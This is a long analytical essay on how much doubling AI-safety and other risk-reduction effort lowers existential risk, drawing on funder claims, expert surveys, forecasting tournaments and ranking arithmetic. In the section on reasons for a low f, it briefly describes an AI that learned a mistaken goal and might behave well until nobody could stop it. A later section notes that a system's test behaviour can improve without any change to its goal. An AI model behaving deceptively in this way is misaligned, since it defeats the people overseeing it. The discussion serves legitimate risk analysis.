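| Jones, quick calculation | 1% more spending | At least 0.01% of the risk | At least 0.7% |
| Jones, full model | One year's GDP | Half of the removable risk | 0.02% at 2026 spending |
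| Shulman and Thornley | Up to $400 billion on three risks | At least 0.1 points out of 1.85 | 0.2% to 3.6% |

The third column contains only assumptions. The last column follows from them, in some cases with further assumptions about duration or how to divide the benefit. Two rows that agree don't independently confirm each other, and the figures near 1% may be close partly because 1% is an obvious number to pick for something small.

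### Reasons to expect a high f

80,000 Hours still calls work on AI risk tractable, though it doesn't estimate what percentage of the risk doubling effort would remove. Its main reason is that people choose how to design and deploy these systems, so they can change those choices. Companies face pressure to make money and political leaders face elections, which leaves important work undone for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Someone willing to do that work may find easy improvements.

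Some of these improvements depend more on adoption than on new research. For example, frontier AI companies could inspect one another for security weaknesses before they release a system. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting such inspections. The prize could change how several of the most important developers behave for a small sum, but it would achieve almost nothing if the companies refused, so the expected f depends on a judgement about corporate politics.

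Coefficient Giving is also optimistic about what additional funding can achieve. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the organisation, says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few people can find and assess projects. It says a new grantmaker can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. An organisation that is hiring has an incentive to describe its vacancies this way, but if it is right, doubling the number of grantmakers would achieve far more than doubling the money alone.

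### Reasons to expect a low f

The central technical problem may be much harder than the work around it. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still went right, because it had learned a goal that produced the correct behaviour in training but not elsewhere. A more capable system might also work out that it should behave well until nobody could stop it. If researchers need a reliable way to rule this out and don't have one, doubling their other achievements may leave most of the risk.

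*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that a safe superintelligence requires two breakthroughs, building the system and solving the safety problem, while a harmful one requires only the first. It compares this with nuclear energy, where physicists built a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but have yet to generate electricity from controlled fusion.

A short deadline limits what doubling AI safety effort can achieve. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, may arrive within a few years. It treats this as a reason to fund more work immediately, because organisations need time to hire and plan. But if new staff take a year to become useful and transformative AI is two years away, doubling the staff adds at most half of the extra work that it would add if they were useful immediately.

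Competition can remove most of the benefit of a good safety method. Shulman and Thornley warn that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. As an invented example, suppose a new method halves the risk at any company that uses it. The method removes half of the total risk if every company adopts it, but only 10% if the only adopters are cautious companies that account for a fifth of the risk. Improving the method through further research could then remove at most 20%, those companies' entire share, whereas a law requiring every company to use it could remove 50%. People who expect a race between careless developers should therefore give a much lower f for technical research than for governance that could constrain those developers.

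80,000 Hours reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls worries about extinction from AI preposterous because people can engineer AI to be safe. His argument is mostly a reason to think the risk is small, and it doesn't imply that doubling safety effort would remove only a small share of that risk.

### Work that makes things worse

Extra effort could also raise the risk. Research that makes AI systems reliably follow instructions also makes them easier to sell, which can draw in investment and bring more powerful systems sooner. A test that fails to detect a hidden problem may persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Political campaigning could provoke a backlash.

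Funders disagree about which projects fall into this category. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers asked a panel of outside organisations to give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on each of 30 to 35 proposed grants. Manifund says the panel advises on proposals where the balance of good and bad effects is "in live debate". If informed people can't agree on whether a project helps or harms, an average f can hide large differences between projects.

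If four-fifths of a doubling goes to helpful projects that remove 3% of the risk, and the other fifth goes to harmful projects that add 2%, the net f is 1%. A funder who could recognise and avoid the harmful projects would triple the benefit while spending less. In that case, f is small because projects are selected poorly, and improving the selection is worth more than another doubling.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that delaying AI development by one year lowers AI risk by about one percentage point, because researchers get another year to work on safety. The delay also exposes humanity for another year to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. Natural hazards such as asteroids add only 0.0001 points a year, and nuclear war and climate change add a few thousandths. New technologies such as synthetic biology are a bigger concern. If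 Ord's 3% risk per century from engineered pandemics is spread evenly, a year's delay adds about 0.03 points. On these numbers, delay still lowers overall risk substantially, though the one-point benefit is the least certain estimate.

Safety research achieves less if its by-products speed up the arrival of superintelligence. If a year's research removes one point of risk but brings superintelligence forward by six months, researchers lose half a year of later work and the net benefit is only half a point.

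### When computers do the research

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten target alignment failures, which are ways an AI system departs from what its developers want. If AI systems can do this cheaply, the amount of safety research could grow very quickly.

Each of the ten failures was a target, so somebody had already identified it and had a way to tell whether a fix worked. The failures most likely to cause a catastrophe may be ones that nobody has noticed, or that appear only when a system is powerful enough to act on them. Fixing the ten could also improve a system's behaviour in tests without changing the goal behind that behaviour. Even if all ten fixes are permanent, nobody knows what share of the existential risk came from those failures. Astronomers can use survey data to estimate how many asteroids remain to be found and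 how dangerous they are, but AI safety researchers have no comparable data on the remaining failures.

Automation also changes what doubling the effort means. 80,000 Hours says it may become feasible to run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that can replace a human engineer. If safety research had the equivalent of 100,000 such workers alongside its 1,100 humans, and the two were interchangeable, doubling the humans would add about 1% to the total. Under logarithmic returns, that would achieve about a sixty-fourth of what doubling the total would. Computing power would then be the input to double, and funders are already buying it. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

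Human and automated researchers may not be interchangeable. If a human has to check each important result before anyone can trust it, and there aren't enough checkers, adding automated researchers won't help. Checking probably matters more in safety than in most fields, because an automated researcher may have the same fault it is supposed to find.

Developers can also use the same machines to make AI more capable. If automation makes safety and capabilities research both ten times faster, the dangerous system arrives in a tenth of the time, and researchers finish only as much safety work beforehand as they would have without automation. Extra computing power helps most when it goes specifically to safety research.

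### Why risk estimates didn't fall as the field grew

In its profile using 2017 figures, 80,000 Hours put annual AI safety funding at $10 million. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 is about 185 times as much, or about seven and a half doublings, although the two totals count somewhat different things. If each doubling removed 10% of the remaining risk and nothing else changed, an initial 10% risk would now be about 4.5%.

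Estimates of the risk haven't fallen that much. A 2016 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. In a later survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. This is mild evidence against a high f, but it can't be used to distinguish a low f from zero. If each doubling cut risk by 1%, the same growth in funding would reduce a 5% risk to 4.6%, and few respondents give estimates that precise.

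Many risk estimates also include future effort. Ord assumed that humanity would work hard on the problem when he gave his 10% figure. If that work happens as he expected, he has no reason to lower the figure, even if the work is very effective. To calculate f, he would also have to estimate the risk with twice the effort he assumed.

Coefficient Giving says many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before. In the straight-line model with a starting risk of 50%, expecting superintelligence in 20 years gives an estimated eventual risk of 30%. If the field then doubles but the expected wait falls to ten years, the estimate is still 30%. Without the doubling it would have been 40%, so the extra work has removed a quarter of the risk.

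## Why the figures are hard to estimate

To find out whether a drug prevents strokes, researchers give it to some patients, withhold it from others and count the strokes. The equivalent trial for f would need many comparable worlds, with effort doubled in half of them. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of worlds in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

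Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe without the extra effort and p₂ is the chance with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| f | A 10% risk falls to | Worlds needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% | 9.9% | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% | 9.99% | 141 million |

We can observe only one world, and its outcome will be very weak evidence of whether the extra effort helped. Suppose the risk this century is 10%, effort doubles, and the century passes safely. The chance of a safe century was 90.1% if the doubling removed 1% of the risk, and 90% if it did nothing. Someone who started out thinking those two possibilities equally likely should end the century 50.03% confident that the doubling helped. Effects on smaller risks are even harder to detect. 80,000 Hours guesses that the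 indirect existential risk from climate change is 1 in 10,000. Detecting that a doubling removed 1% of that risk would require comparing about 1.6 billion worlds with doubled effort to the same number without it.

### Effort follows danger

Without a trial, historical comparisons of effort and risk can be misleading, because people put more effort into a problem when it gets more dangerous. Suppose the risk from some technology would double from 5% to 10% if nobody responded, but funders double their spending, which cuts the risk by a tenth, to 9%. An analyst who measured risk and spending perfectly, but didn't know what would have happened otherwise, would conclude that doubling effort raises risk by 80%.

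Reverse causation can make useful work look harmful. Work can also look more useful than it is if funders move into a field just after a breakthrough has made progress easy, because the analyst may credit their money with gains that would have happened anyway.

To isolate the effect of effort, economists look for changes in effort that had nothing to do with the danger or the prospects for progress. For example, a large donor might lose a fortune in an unrelated business, which would shrink the fields that relied on the donor. Such a change would help show whether effort affects risk, but researchers would still have to measure the risk before and after.

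The delay between research and its effect on risk also distorts estimates. Suppose the delay is ten years and the field grows by 25% a year. This year's reduction in risk then comes from work done when the field was about a ninth of its present size. Dividing that reduction by this year's budget gives about a ninth of the true reduction per dollar, and an analyst who doesn't know the length of the delay can't correct for this.

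### Measures that stand in for risk

Minor incidents and near misses are more common than catastrophes, so analysts have more to count. To detect a 10% fall in the rate of incidents, they would need a period long enough to produce about 1,500 incidents at the old rate, and an equally long period at the new one. Detecting a 1% fall would require periods long enough to produce about 156,000 at the old rate. Detecting a 10% fall is feasible in some fields. But catastrophes may have different causes from minor incidents, in which case a change in the rate of minor incidents needn't indicate a similar change in the rate of catastrophes.

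Laboratory skill is another possible proxy. In 2025, the group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to large language models improves people's practical skill in a biology laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial can properly measure the improvement in skill, but an estimate of f requires converting that improvement into a change in risk, and the conversion is the forecasters' judgement.

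Sometimes even the proxy is hard to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that gaps in data and evaluation methods make it hard to set a credible baseline for AI's contribution to biological risk or to track how it changes. Many of the experts it consulted were still confident that meaningful risk reduction is achievable today. They may well be right, since one can know that a safeguard helps without knowing the baseline risk, but we can't derive a percentage reduction from their confidence.

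### What experts say about the risk

Because there are no trials and the proxies are poor, most estimates come from asking people. The largest such exercise on existential risk was a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave probabilities, wrote out their reasons and debated one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the AI specialists' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

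Medians hide most of the disagreement. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Participants later suggested practical reasons, such as hasty notes, slow replies and comment threads poorly suited to discussing complicated assumptions.

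The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two sides' risk estimates. Learning the answer to one of the best near-term questions they found was expected to close the gap by only about one point. The two sides would therefore probably still disagree after the most informative events of the next few years.

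Experts still disagree in newer surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The survey also found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

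It is hard to know whose estimates to trust. Superforecasters predicted the results of the laboratory skills trial better than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. In the 2022 tournament, however, the specialists who did best on near-term questions didn't give systematically higher or lower long-term risks than the other specialists, so a good record doesn't favour either the higher or the lower estimates. The people who volunteer are also unusual. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the specialists dropped out.

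### Wording and mood

The form of a question can affect the answer more than its subject does. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Nobody knows how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the format, and the institute didn't run the same test on experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on people who had already thought about the topic. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would exceed any plausible effect of doubling effort.

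Opinions can also change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard that lasted about an hour. Soares, who runs an institute that warns about AI, gave a talk and then held a discussion with Kestin. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average rose by 12 percentage points among people who had known little about the subject, and fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, though only two of the ten changed their answers.

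The audience was self-selected, and the survey wasn't designed to measure the effect of safety work. But a shift of six points is about 60 times the 0.1-point fall expected if the risk starts at 10% and f is 1%. People also answered in bands 5 to 20 points wide, so most could have revised their view by several points without changing their answer.

Even a single set of answers can give two different baselines. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the question that Kestin and Soares adapted had a median answer of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. If doubling effort removes 1% of the risk, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points using the median or 0.16 using the mean.

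### Subtracting two guesses

One way to estimate f from such surveys is to ask for the risk at today's effort and at twice that effort, then subtract. This works badly when the effect is small. Suppose each answer has a typical error of three percentage points and the two errors are independent. The difference then has a typical error of 4.2 points (3 × √2), which is 42 times the 0.1-point effect. Averaging the answers of 7,200 people would reduce the error to 0.05 points if each person's errors were independent of everyone else's, but they surely aren't independent, because experts read the same papers and talk to one another.

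When one person gives both answers, the errors mostly cancel, because someone who overestimates the risk in one answer will overestimate it in the other. But they have to cancel almost perfectly. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between the two errors, the difference between the answers has a typical error of 0.42 points. People also round, so hardly anyone who says 10% to the first question would say 9.9% to the second.

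It is better to ask directly what fraction of the risk a doubling of effort would remove. Two people who put the risk at 10% and 0.1% can agree that this fraction, f, is a hundredth, because f doesn't depend on the size of the risk in the way that the absolute reduction does. People tend to answer a direct question with round numbers, but they at least have to think about the work itself.

### Studies that ask about the remedy

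A few studies have come close to this. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates of the annual risk in 2028.

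| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures to stop people tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they remove 68% of the risk in that scenario. This isn't an f of 68%, because it is the effect of having the safeguards fully in place and leaves out what it would take to put them there. If doubling the effort on safeguards made their adoption 2 percentage points more likely, it would remove about 1.4% of the risk (2% of 68%).

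These experts were also badly wrong about timing. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Their estimates of the safeguards' effect could still be good, but the experts were estimating for a situation they thought was years away.

Nuclear risk is a useful comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than ten million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1%. Six policies would together halve the risk if governments fully implemented them all. One of them is a system of reviews to find and fix ways a weapon could be launched by accident. According to *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a presentation of the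 results, experts thought these reviews would remove 20% of the risk, and superforecasters thought 10%.

The two groups therefore differ twofold on the fraction of risk removed but tenfold on the amount (1 percentage point for the experts and 0.1 for the superforecasters). This is mildly encouraging for estimating f, because people who disagree about the size of a risk may disagree less about the fraction a given measure removes, but the comparison covers only one policy.

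For AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, both with business as usual and with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing one. With mitigations, only five were above 10%, though all 24 were above 5%.

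These thresholds give rough limits on the mitigations' effect. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% without mitigations and stayed above 10% with them, so the mitigations removed at most 53% of it. The chance from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%, a reduction of 40% to 70%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers show "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The estimates also cover the mitigations only as a package and don't include what it would cost.

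*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances in each of 105 areas of technical research. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5 (tractability), and separately rated whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce severe harm (importance). The survey multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise". Monitoring AI agents, for instance, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, with nine people rating each.

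The survey is a sensible way to find areas worth a closer look, but its scores can't be turned into f. Respondents can agree that progress would be "significant" without estimating how much risk it would remove. The promise score only runs from 1 to 25, so it can't show a hundredfold difference between two areas, even if everyone knew about it. The highest-ranked area's score is based on only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Respondents thought eight areas, including the security of AI companies' hardware and supply chains, were very important but unlikely to progress much with $10 million over two years. In those areas, the returns on a small budget may be a poor guide to the returns on a large one.

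None of these studies asked what a doubling of effort would do to existential risk.

### How the uncertainty reaches a ranking

Uncertainty about f matters only if it could change what people decide. Suppose we know only that f for each of two problems lies between 0.1% and 10%, evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale, and that the two values are independent. The median of each is 1%. The mean is higher, at (10% − 0.1%) ÷ ln 100, or 2.15%, because the high values pull it up.

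If one problem scores ten times higher on importance and neglectedness combined, the other ranks higher overall only if its f is more than ten times as large. If the range of f covers W factors of ten and the first problem's lead is L factors of ten, the chance of this is (W − L)² ÷ 2W², which is one in eight when W = 2 and L = 1.

| Range of f for both problems | A 3-fold lead is overturned | A 10-fold lead | A 100-fold lead |
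|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 29% | 12.5% | never |
| 0.01% to 10% | 35% | 22% | 5.6% |
| 0.01% to 100% | 39% | 28% | 12.5% |

The bottom row covers the full range of 80,000 Hours' rubric. The size of the lead is usually uncertain too. If the tenfold lead could be anywhere from no lead to a hundredfold lead, again with each factor of ten equally likely, the 12.5% in the top row rises to 16.7%.

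The word "never" depends on the range having fixed limits. With a bell curve of the same spread on a log scale instead of the flat range, a tenfold lead is overturned 11% of the time and a hundredfold lead 0.7% of the time.

Correlation between the errors in the two estimates can matter more than the shape of the curves. If governments turn out to be good at cooperating, work on both AI and climate change will probably go better than expected, and the two errors partly cancel in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 on the bell curves, a tenfold lead is overturned 4% of the time. The correlation could also be negative, since rapid progress in AI might leave less time for safety research while making clean energy cheaper. With a correlation of −0.5, a tenfold lead is overturned 16% of the time and a hundredfold lead 2.3% of the time.

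Estimates for different problems can also be correlated because the same person made them. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. If someone is similarly optimistic about what effort can achieve in every field, that bias largely cancels in a ranking when they assessed both problems, but not when an AI specialist scores AI and a climate specialist scores climate change.

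A donor who wants to do the most good on average should still choose the problem with the tenfold lead, despite the one-in-eight chance of being wrong. These numbers are more useful for deciding how much to spend on tractability research, which is worth most when the other factors are close. Learning the true f of both problems before choosing would raise the expected good by only 1.6% in this case, compared with 59% if the two problems started level.

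Two problems can also have the same median f but different means. If f lies between 0.1% and 10% for one problem and between 0.5% and 2% for the other, both medians are 1%, but the means are 2.15% and 1.08%, so the less understood problem looks twice as good. Widening its range to between 0.01% and 100% raises its mean to almost 11%. The arithmetic is correct if the range is right, but admitting more uncertainty makes a cause look better, so the top of the range needs at least as much scrutiny as the middle.

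### The two-envelopes problem

A ranking needs only the ratio of one f to the other, but averaging that ratio directly leads to the two-envelope paradox. Suppose one envelope holds twice as much money as another, and someone hands you one of them at random. If yours holds $100, the other seems equally likely to hold $200 or $50, an average of $125, so you should swap. But the same reasoning would apply if you had been given the other envelope.

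The two ranges from 0.1% to 10% produce the same effect. Averaged over all the possibilities, the ratio of f for AI safety to f for climate change is 4.6, and so is the inverse ratio. An assessor who reports only one of these averages makes one cause look better without having learned anything about it. The error is large enough to reverse a ranking. If climate change were four times ahead on the other factors, the first average would still favour AI safety, by 4.6 to 4.

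This happens because the average of a ratio gives most weight to cases where the denominator is tiny. The remedy is to calculate the expected good from each problem separately, in one fixed unit such as lives saved, before comparing them. Here both means are 2.15%, so their ratio is 1 and climate change still has a fourfold lead.

Choosing the unit is harder when its value is uncertain. Someone unsure how much future generations matter could measure everything in present lives or in futures preserved, and might get a different ranking from each, with no mathematical rule for choosing between them.

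### Estimating the whole or the parts

John Halstead, working with the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued that people should often avoid f altogether. An assessor who knows all three factors as 80,000 Hours defines them already knows how much good another dollar does, so the only reason to estimate the factors separately is that they are easier to guess. When an assessor can estimate the good another dollar does directly, using the factors adds work. It requires knowing the size of the whole problem and the total spent on it, neither of which the donor may need, and it assumes diminishing returns.

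He borrows an example from the development economist Lant Pritchett. A well-tested anti-poverty programme returns about $1.70 in benefits per dollar. Employing all the world's economists for 50 years might have cost $300 billion. China's change of economic policy produced perhaps $14 trillion in extra output. If the economists' only effect in those 50 years was to make that change 4 percentage points more likely, their work returned an expected $560 billion, or nearly $1.90 per dollar. Pritchett's calculation doesn't require knowing how neglected economics is, or what share of world poverty it could solve.

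Halstead proposed a looser version of the framework for cases where a direct estimate is too hard. He suggested first comparing problems on importance and neglectedness, which are easier to measure, and then judging whether everything else that makes progress easy or hard, such as political opposition and the need for coordination, differs enough to reverse the ranking. This gives no total score, which he considered appropriate for a rough method. He thought high-stakes decisions required detailed argument about whether, for example, technical AI safety research can make progress.

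One person replied that, for AI safety, the separate factors are easier to estimate than the good $1,000 would do. They had no idea what that figure was and wouldn't recognise a wrong answer. They felt somewhat more confident about the value of solving the problem, the effect of doubling effort and the amount now being spent, and could check whether each estimate was plausible, though they agreed that the effect of doubling was the hardest of the three to estimate. They also found Halstead's second step awkward because it asks people to judge how easy progress is while ignoring how crowded the field is. Another commenter doubted that there was any real difference, since anyone who estimates the effect of a 10% increase must have some idea of what solving the problem would cost.

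The choice between estimating factors separately and guessing their product directly depends on which method has the smaller error. If each of three factors could be wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7. That is better than a direct guess that could be wrong by a factor of 100, but worse than one that could be wrong by a factor of 4. Pritchett had a specific event to work with and records of what it was worth. Existential risk has no equivalent, so estimating the factors separately may be the only option. But an assessor can judge whether a separate guess at f is plausible only with some idea of what the extra people would do.

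### Building an estimate from a programme

For that reason, a better estimate starts with a specific programme. For example, a hypothetical campaign might spend $20 million to get governments and AI companies to adopt the safeguards that Williams and colleagues asked about. If the groups already working on this would spend $20 million over the same period, the campaign would double the effort.

The next step is to write down each link between the money and the risk:

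| Link | Central guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance that the safeguards are adopted | 2 points | 0.5 to 5 |
| Chance that AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Fall in annual risk in that case, from the survey | 0.85 points | held fixed |
| Years for which the safeguards make a difference | 5 | held fixed |

Multiplying the central guesses gives a fall in risk of 0.0085 percentage points. Calculating f, the fraction of the risk that the campaign removes, also requires an explicit baseline. At 0.3% a year, the risk over five years is 1.5%, so f is about 0.6%. Using all the low values gives 0.07%, and using all the high ones gives 2.8%. This forty-fold range is probably too wide, since the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but it also leaves out any error in the survey's figures.

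Writing the links down exposes mistakes that a single number would hide. Someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly might raise the second guess from 10% to 50%, but they would then have to raise the 0.3% baseline too, because an annual risk of 1.25% in half of all cases already contributes 0.63%. With both changed, the fall in risk is five times as large as before, but f only doubles, to about 1.2%.

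An independent check should use different evidence. For this campaign, an analyst could check how often past campaigns of similar size changed a law that would otherwise have stayed the same. The 2 points look reasonable if the rate is one in 50, but not if it is one in 1,000. A funder can also add up the claims of everyone it supports. If 100 grantees each say they remove 2% of the same risk, the claims add up to 200%, so at least some of them must be too high.

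None of this requires everyone to agree about the danger at the outset. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the forecasters in its laboratory skills study saw the results of a trial that tested only one of the steps that could lead to harm. After seeing those results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range.
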